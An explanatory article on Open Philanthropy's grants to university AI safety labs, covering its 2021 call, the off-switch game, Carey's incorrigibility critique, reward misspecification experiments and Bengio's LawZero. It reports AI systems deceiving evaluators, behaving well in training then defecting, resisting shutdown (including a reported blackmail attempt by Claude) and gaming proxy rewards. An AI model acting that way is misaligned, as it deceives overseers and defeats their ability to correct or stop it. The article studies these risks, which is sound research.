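# University labs funded by Open Philanthropy for technical AI safety and interpretability

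## How Open Philanthropy paid for safety research at universities

From 2016, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid university professors and their students to study how to keep advanced AI systems safe and how neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind most modern AI, work internally. Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Percy Liang at Stanford and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal were among the first to receive large grants. Open Philanthropy added about two dozen more researchers through an open competition in 2021 and 2022. Few other donors cared about the subject at the time, so its choice of professors and what it asked of them probably did a good deal to shape academic research in the field.

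Most of the money came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends and keeps its own record of them. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that she had always meant Open Philanthropy's research to serve other donors as well. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

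### The worry about advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the idea behind the programme in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He used "transformative AI" to mean future systems that cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of such systems arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Open Philanthropy would make a larger "bet" on this cause for the year than on its other causes.

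Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be mostly good, but he and his colleagues feared a global catastrophe through misuse, accidents or wider damage to society. Open Philanthropy saw technical research mainly as a way to prevent the accidents. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, the program officer in charge, distinguished strategic risks, which come from how governments and other powerful actors respond to AI, from misalignment risks, which come from systems that do not reliably do what people want.

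AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their designers intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training often aims to maximize a score given by a reward function, and a system can score highly without behaving as its developers intended. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working on inputs that are unusual or chosen to fool it. Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

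### Grants to one professor at a time

At first, Open Philanthropy investigated grants individually and made each one after talks with an individual researcher, rather than holding a competition. *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, its public write-up of a 2017 grant, describes the steps in some detail.

Dewey began with a planning grant of $25,000 so that Liang could spend significant time on the application. Liang then described the problems he meant to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Two outside technical advisers read the proposal and recommended funding it, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. The resulting grant lasted four years and paid for about three graduate students as well as Liang's own research. He expected to spend about a fifth of his research time on the agenda.

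Open Philanthropy funded the work without first settling the disagreements. It kept the agenda loose and planned to discuss them over time, with a thorough check-in every six months and an informal talk about once a month when both sides had time. Dewey had some reason to be patient, because Liang had already changed his mind about one line of research he had doubted. Open Philanthropy planned to base its renewal decision on the advisers' view of the work, Liang's next steps and how well the lab had drawn students into the field. It renewed the support in 2021.

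The write-up lists three aims for such grants: bringing younger researchers into AI safety, making progress on technical problems, and establishing AI safety more firmly as an academic field. Only the second concerns research results, so a grant could succeed on the funder's terms if a professor's students went into safety work, even if none of the papers made an AI system safer. Judging these grants by their research results alone would therefore leave out two of their aims.

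Some help also reached campuses through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that uses donations to give university groups staff and services.

### The open call of 2021

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy tried a different method, a request for proposals (RFP), in which a funder publicly names research directions and invites anyone to apply. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, helped write it. *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* opens with an account of the danger by two Open Philanthropy staff members, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal. They imagined a large neural network trained on rewards from human evaluators, and described four ways this could fail.

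- Inadequate feedback. The system's behaviour is so complex that people cannot judge it, or cannot judge it in reasonable time, and so they reward the wrong things.
- Deceiving evaluators. The system has picked up a bad objective and understands people and its own training well enough to produce work that looks good on the surface and has bad consequences.
- Competent misgeneralization. The feedback is good and so is the behaviour in training, but in unfamiliar circumstances the system keeps its skills and pursues an objective nobody wanted. This is goal misgeneralization under another name.
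- Deceptive misgeneralization. A system with a bad objective behaves perfectly throughout training so that its developers will release it, and acts on the objective afterwards.

A system that deceives its evaluators is already misbehaving during training, so a better evaluator might catch it. But with deceptive misgeneralization, there is no misbehavior to catch until the system is released. Beckstead and Bergal traced the idea of deceptive misgeneralization to philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

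Applicants had to fit their project into one of four research directions. Researchers working on measuring and forecasting risks would look for early signs of these failures and study how they change as systems improve. Techniques for enhancing human feedback, now usually called scalable oversight, directly addressed the problem of inadequate feedback. Interpretability might reveal a bad objective before circumstances led the system to act on it. Truthful and honest AI would help evaluators, since a system that accurately reports the consequences of its actions is easier to reward correctly. None of the four was explicitly meant to fix deceptive misgeneralization. Interpretability seems the closest, because it does not depend on the system's outward behaviour.

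The application consisted of a CV, a budget, a duration and a project description of two to five pages, which covered the planned steps, the hoped-for result and how it would help to avoid the failures above. Applicants could request up to $1 million over at most two years. Open Philanthropy extended the original deadline of 10 January 2022 by a week. Staff planned to finish a first round of review by late February, question or interview some of the remaining applicants, and decide by late March. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. The grants were not renewable, though Open Philanthropy said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for something larger. This arrangement is much less secure than Liang's for a professor who has to support a doctoral student for about five years.

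### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022 and has since revised the list at least twice. The names below come from the latest version, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, dated May 2025.

| Direction | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | David Bau (Northeastern), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
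| Measuring and forecasting risks | David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Enhancing human feedback | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts, Amherst), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Victor Veitch (Chicago) |
| Truthful and honest AI | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (New York University), Dan Klein (Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina) |
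| Other | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

Open Philanthropy's original list, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, had 24 names and a total of $14,459,002. Four of the names, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor, had no institution beside them. By March 2024 Open Philanthropy had dropped all four, added Ganguli, Kang and Krueger, and raised the total to $15,700,072. The May 2025 version added Belinkov, for 24 names and a total of $16,604,737. Open Philanthropy didn't explain the changes in the lists. The call had been open to anyone, but after the changes Clark was the only person listed from outside a university or degree-granting institute.

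None of the three versions gives individual amounts. Dividing the latest total by the 24 people listed gives a mean of about $692,000, which is consistent with a ceiling of $1 million. The mean is only a rough guide to what any one lab received, partly because a theorist with one student needs far less than a group that trains large models. The lists may also be incomplete, since they are introduced with "recipients include". The total may still contain money for the four people no longer listed, in which case 28 people shared it and the mean falls to about $593,000.

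### Slow spending, then a rush

In its early years of work on AI safety, Open Philanthropy funded academic research, new policy institutions and training for people who wanted to enter the field. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, chief executive Alexander Berger and president Emily Oehlsen explain that the field was so young that few measures were obviously useful, and that colleagues could not tell whether tighter regulation would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

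Open Philanthropy did not increase its spending on safety research as fast as AI advanced. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported about $50 million in commitments to technical safety research in 2024 and wrote, "I think that rate of spending was too slow." He attributed the slow pace to difficulty hiring qualified senior people, including a failed search for an outside expert to run the programme, and to "disappointment with the returns" to earlier technical grants. In hindsight, he thought he and his colleagues had been slow to see how better AI models were making safety research more productive.

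Berger's remark about returns is the closest the funder's chief executive has come to a verdict on the academic grants. It is unflattering but vague, because he did not separate professors from nonprofits or say which grants had disappointed. A year later, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he was prouder of the early bets on AI safety, but he gave MATS as his example rather than a professor's lab. MATS is a training programme for safety researchers that some people around Stanford started as a side project.

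Open Philanthropy began to catch up with a second call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which was open until April 2025. It covered 21 research areas in five clusters, from attempts to provoke misbehaviour in language models to mathematical theories of how they generalise. Staff planned to spend roughly $40 million in five months, and more if good applications came in. They also made it easier to apply. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, with a reply due in about two weeks and a decision in about two months. Grants were to run from $50,000 to $5 million, and this was the first of these calls to offer start-up packages for academics opening a new lab.

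Coefficient Giving put its 2025 spending on technical safety at $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. That was more than three times the 2024 figure of $46 million. The $46 million is presumably a later count of what Berger had rounded to $50 million. The organisation directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, and Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. The change of name from Open Philanthropy was part of the same expansion. The organisation turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join, and donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

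Universities still receive some of this money. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for work on the safety of systems that coordinate several AI agents. But the largest sums now go elsewhere. In November 2025 Redwood Research, a nonprofit, received $36 million, more than twice the combined total for all the winners of the 2021 call. Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise much in 2026, because staff wanted to spend time creating new organisations that could use large grants later. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious safety projects, is one result.

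### Other places to apply

Professors had few alternatives to Open Philanthropy in 2017, but they have more now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads what is probably the largest public scheme, the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million and named the first 60 grantees, chosen from more than 800 applications. They include Ganguli and LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, so some of the new money supports people whom Open Philanthropy backed earlier.

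TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), notes from a funding seminar for Ohio State University faculty, lists four open calls from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Two are relevant to AI safety, with one offering up to $5 million, and possibly more, for research on trustworthy AI and the other $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability. In March 2026, TDAI found two rolling programmes at Coefficient Giving, for field-building and individual careers, neither of which was for technical research. Among AI companies, Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for its training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), and OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, which Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back.

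*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its data warrant some caution because they show interpretability receiving roughly $1 million in grants, while the six interpretability researchers on the 2022 awards list would alone account for about $4 million if each had received the mean award.

### The objection that one donor steers the field

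If one fortune pays for much of a young field, its owners' beliefs may decide which questions researchers ask and who gets hired to ask them. In the best-known academic criticism, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues looked more broadly at how a close-knit community spread its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of them worked, summarised their concern that members of this community now sit in companies, universities and policy organisations, and that their claims gain influence in debates about AI's harms before outsiders have understood the moral convictions behind them. Grants to professors are one way that could happen, though they also expose the ideas to colleagues who do not share them. Transformer's *The perils of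 AI safety’s insularity* makes the opposite complaint, that the field built its own institutions outside academia and lost some of academia's strengths.

A newer version of the objection is about the source of the donors' wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is starting to depend on those companies' share prices, because the next wave of donations depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz's wealth already depends heavily on AI, and asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. Such a crash would affect professors less than a nonprofit like Redwood, because universities pay most of their salaries, but their doctoral students might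 be less protected.

Open Philanthropy responds to the charge of steering research by saying that it left agendas open. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it funded many people who disagreed with it and with one another about the risks, and called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug." They mentioned an essay contest whose top prize went to a paper that strongly challenged the organisation's own thinking. The terms of Liang's grant support Open Philanthropy's claim, at least for the grants that followed long talks with one professor.

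Open Philanthropy's open calls favoured some research questions over others. In 2021, applicants had to explain how their project would help with dangers the funder had defined, and staff promised to examine that part critically. In 2025, staff starred their favourite topics and set a higher bar for the others, while conceding that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with." Proposals outside the 21 listed areas were welcome but had lower priority. Nobody told grantees what to find, but applicants could see in advance which questions were more likely to be funded. Berger seems aware of the problem. In his 2026 letter, he warned against the "strategic funder" who treats grantees "almost like subcontractors", but he also asked his staff to take more ownership of the problems they work on and left each team to find its own balance.

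## The first grants to Berkeley, Stanford and Montreal, 2016–2018

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its leader, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy wanted a place where curious researchers could learn about AI safety and perhaps move into the field, and its staff knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority to Russell who focused more on the risks that worried them.

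Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He already had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but most of it was committed and $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years. He would not have announced a centre without substantial new money, so this is one of the clearer cases of a grant changing what a university did.

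Staff also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so Russell would have to raise nearly as much elsewhere to reach that level. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the forecast's outcome.

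Judging indirectly from later grants, the centre probably passed the spending mark at some point, though perhaps not by 2018. In November 2019 Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* recorded another $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it updated in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year from one donor.

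### The off-switch game

CHAI's central idea is that a machine should be unsure what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked this out for a very simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They thanked both CHAI and Open Philanthropy for support.

They started from a problem that Russell summarized as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

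In the game, a robot is considering an action. It aims to produce value for a human, but only she knows what the action is worth to her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

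| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the robot believes, waiting for a rational human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the action only when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

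But people make mistakes, and in this example waiting becomes worse than acting once the human's error rate, e, exceeds 0.4, which is also the robot's probability that the action is bad. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good would override anyone who erred more than 5% of the time.

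Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that curve, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the action's real value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were triggered at random. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about its task and the toddler's choices reveal almost nothing about the driving, so the car should not offer the child an off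 switch.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making machines as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. "The Off-Switch Game" also notes that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about the action elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### Carey's objection

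The proof also depends on the robot having the right kind of uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when it does not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine works out a person's goals from what she does.)

In Carey's example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the plan's value as 2 or 54. The faulty robot is uncertain about the plan's value but does not consider −50 possible. Both values it considers are greater than 1, so it carries out the plan whatever the human orders, even a shutdown. A faulty robot faces a harmful plan in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than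 2, the human would do better never to start the robot.

The Berkeley group had already proposed a safeguard in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, then checks whether its model of the human would have predicted those orders. If the model predicted them poorly, the robot defers from then on. Carey agreed that this would catch some errors, but found a case it would miss. A robot that cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, will seem to predict the human perfectly, pass the test and then choose the bad one.

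Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system was full of mistakes. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe one within the Berkeley framework. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrongly specified models as future work, so the two sides were fairly close. The theorem is correct, but it offers little protection against programmers' mistakes, which are one of the main reasons to want an off switch.

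Later work relaxed the other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covered any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) dropped the assumption that everyone can see all the relevant facts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) found that a machine watching a perfectly rational person cannot become certain of her goal from observation alone if every action that suits it would also suit another goal.

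In 2016, Russell and his co-authors saw the danger as an accidental mismatch between the objectives of machines and people. They thought that switching off an advanced system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, at Go. In later tests, Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

### Two other Berkeley grants

Two more Berkeley grants were separate from CHAI's funding but are easily confused with it, because Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel were also among the centre's original investigators. The first, $1,450,016 in October 2017, went to Sergey Levine and Dragan. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes a four-year project on how badly specified objectives lead robots to misbehave. Each professor would spend about a fifth of their time on it, with help from four graduate students.

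The second grant, $1,145,000 over three years, went to Abbeel and Aviv Tamar in November 2018, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*. They were to study how generative models, which learn to produce realistic data such as images, could make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. The work covered image classifiers and systems that learn by imitation or from rewards.

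### Percy Liang at Stanford

Percy Liang's main grant, for $1,337,600, ran from July 2017 to July 2021 and followed the $25,000 planning grant. He meant to choose among four topics:

- robustness to attacks on machine-learning systems;
- verification that a system's code does what it should;
- systems that know when they are unsure;
- the use of language, such as English, to tell a system what its goals are.

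Liang thought he could make measurable progress on these, and that the resulting principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, although that would be much harder to judge. Open Philanthropy attributed its disagreements with him mostly to differing intuitions. Staff thought the most likely reason not to renew the grant would be that Liang had found alignment research a poor fit for himself or his students. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in November 2021, providing $1,500,000 over three years.

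### A guarantee against every attack

An image classifier can fail on a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences, and others kept breaking them with stronger attacks. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) wanted a guarantee that would hold against every attack of a given size, including attacks nobody had yet invented. The paper is on the first of Liang's four topics and came out half a year into the grant, but the timing does not prove that the grant paid for it.

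Testing every possible alteration takes far too long, so they calculated a ceiling on the damage instead.

1. Take the network's score for a wrong answer minus its score for the right one, and call this f. An attack succeeds if it pushes f above zero.
2. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, then f can rise by at most ε times the steepest slope within reach, where the slope adds up the effects of all the pixels.
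3. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope depends on the image only through the sensitivity of each hidden unit, a number between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues allowed any combination of these numbers, including some that no real image could produce. This can raise the ceiling but never lower it, so the guarantee still holds.
4. Finding the largest slope is still a very hard problem, similar to one that computer scientists call MAXCUT. They replaced it with a semidefinite program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently, whose answer is never smaller than the true one.

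If f stays below zero even at the ceiling, no permitted attack can change the network's answer for that image. The network also had to be trained to keep the ceiling low, because on networks trained in the usual way, the ceiling was too high to guarantee anything useful.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with changes of at most 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered digits, and the certificate proved that no attack within that limit could raise the error rate above 35%. A strong known attack raised it to about 16%, so the true worst case lay between those two figures.

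That guarantee was real, but weak for such an easy task. A rival method from Zico Kolter and Eric Wong proved a ceiling of 26% for a network of the same design. It also worked on deeper networks, and with four layers the ceiling was 5.7%.

Better methods soon replaced the original certificate. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, published later in 2018 by the same three authors, extended the approach to networks of any depth built from a common type of unit. It gave useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained to suit it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* then described the first certified defence to work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs. The defence used a technique from privacy research, adding random noise to limit how much a small change to the input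 can affect the output.

### From proofs to measurement

Liang's later grants paid for testing large models. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for another engineer on Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations*. Bommasani, Zhang and colleagues, including Liang, presented HELM as the work of a 50-person team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Developers had been testing their models on different tasks, which made the models hard to compare. HELM puts many models through the same tests, which cover issues such as fairness and disinformation as well as accuracy.

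CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* now includes versions for medical tasks and for models that process audio. Liang also leads a project to measure how good AI agents are at cybersecurity tasks. Open Philanthropy gave the project $2,937,000, almost as much as his four earlier grants combined, through a separate call for proposals.

Liang's public comments on risk are restrained. When his centre launched HELM, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published a case for being "measured" amid the excitement and fear, and for finding out "what this technology can and can't do, what risks it poses". This argument for gathering evidence leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

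### Yoshua Bengio in Montreal

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila. Of this, $1.6 million was for Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy's staff hoped that an interest in safety would spread from Bengio's lab, because many of the best young researchers in machine learning spent time there before moving on.

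Money was not the lab's main constraint. Bengio said he could use $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy granted the full amount. Some of its advisers doubted parts of his plan, but staff left him free to change direction. Staff expected to renew the grant in 2020 if the research was going well and they and Bengio understood each other better. They expected that they probably would not renew it if he spent half or more of the money on directions they found unpromising.

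Open Philanthropy does not appear to have renewed its 2017 grant to Mila. Its next grant to the institute, $237,931 in November 2021, was for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood, the question of whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Mila* also lists $50,000 for a workshop in May 2023 and $2 million for safety research in May 2024. Open Philanthropy described the 2024 grant as two years of support for the institute and did not mention the 2017 grant, whereas its write-ups of the later CHAI and Liang grants mention the earlier ones. This doesn't show that Bengio's work fell short of Open Philanthropy's expectations, since he may not have asked for more funding.

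### Bengio's change of mind

In 2017 staff at Open Philanthropy saw "significant overlap" between Bengio's views on AI safety and their own. But in an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long minimized his colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote. He wrote that he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed his mind. The 2017 grant may have brought safety research into his lab, but it evidently did not convince him that the danger was close.

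In 2023 Bengio was the lead signatory of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The companies carried on, and in spring 2024 he began work on what became LawZero (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). The nonprofit launched in June 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff in Mila's building. Bengio is its scientific director and remains a professor at Montréal and an adviser to Mila.

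Bengio's current explanation of the danger is close to Russell's coffee example. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he wrote that AI systems first learn to imitate people, who pursue goals, and then learn by trial and error to pursue goals themselves. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system may resist replacement even though nobody trained it to. He expects such behaviour to become more serious as systems improve, unless developers change how they train them.

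Russell's robot has a goal but is uncertain about what it is, whereas Bengio wants to build a system with no goals, which he calls Scientist AI. It would predict what is true without trying to please or persuade anyone. LawZero would first use it as a guardrail that checks other AI systems and blocks dangerous actions. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had published a formal safety case for the design. The guardrail would still have to recognise new kinds of harmful actions, and companies would have to agree to use it.

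Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reported that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier, but that his optimism about a technical solution had since risen "by a big margin". Bengio admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this confidence, and warned that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands.

He is much less hopeful about the companies. In his October 2026 letter, he urged people who put safety first to leave them and said that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. That month, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. In November, he told CBS News, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

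## Steinhardt, Bau and Bowman on measuring, interpreting and supervising language models

Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the certified-defence paper as Percy Liang's doctoral student at Stanford. He then worked at OpenAI and started his own group at Berkeley, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years for his students to work on robustness, how machines can learn what people value, and how to combine the preferences of many people.

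Later grants mostly bought computing power. In March 2022, Hofvarpnir Studios received $1,443,540 to build and run a computing cluster for Steinhardt's lab, which CHAI could also use (Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*). The lab received another $2,587,634 for computing in May 2025 (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*), and Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 for day-to-day operations. The four grants total about $5.2 million, more than three-quarters of it for computing, whereas Liang's 2017 grant mainly paid for people.

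Steinhardt was closer to the funder than most grantees. A career profile from Lessie lists a past role as a technical adviser at Open Philanthropy, though the public page for his 2019 grant doesn't mention it. The index *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* shows that he also wrote the section on measuring and forecasting risks for the 2021 call with Bergal and Beckstead. He is not on the list of winners, and there is no sign that he wrote the terms of his own award, but Open Philanthropy should have disclosed the advisory role on the grant page if it predated the grant.

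### When a more capable agent does worse

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what happens as systems trained on these substitute rewards become more capable. They thanked Open Philanthropy for supporting Steinhardt.

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed reward functions in four simulations. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for harsh acceleration. Others replaced a goal with a different measure of the same idea, or measured the right thing in only part of the area that mattered. They trained agents on each flawed reward, using neural networks of very different sizes, and then scored the agents on the true reward.

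| Simulation | True goal | Flawed rewards | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid policy | Balance of health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points scored with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | Low expected cost to the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

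In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes but reward high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50. If the tenth car stands still on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 60 and the average is 54, but the tenth car never finishes its commute. Small networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp.

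Pan and colleagues called such a jump a phase transition. It is a problem for anyone who tests small systems and extrapolates, because the small networks gave little warning. Checking that the two rewards usually rise and fall together would not have helped much either, because they were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which the agents went wrong.

The count of five failures depends on how one defines the true goal. In the Covid simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because early restrictions are unpopular. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's medical risk but made treatment more expensive. Many doctors would prefer the larger network in both cases, so the traffic results are the clearest evidence.

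The group also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%.

### Forecasting AI progress

In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four tests over the next four years. Open Philanthropy had signed a $147,180 contract with Hypermind for AI forecasts that March (*Hypermind — AI Forecasting*), though the page does not show whether the money paid for this contest. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

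| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered by an attacker) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the best score on MATH, a benchmark Steinhardt's group had created, was 6.9%. He was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022. He also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting team, about $2,500 for a separate prediction. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

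The result was surprising partly because somebody chose to train a large model on a great deal of mathematical text, which forecasters could not have predicted from trend lines. Progress was less encouraging in robustness, the safety-related area and the subject of Steinhardt's work with Liang. It was the only one of the four areas to improve more slowly than forecast.

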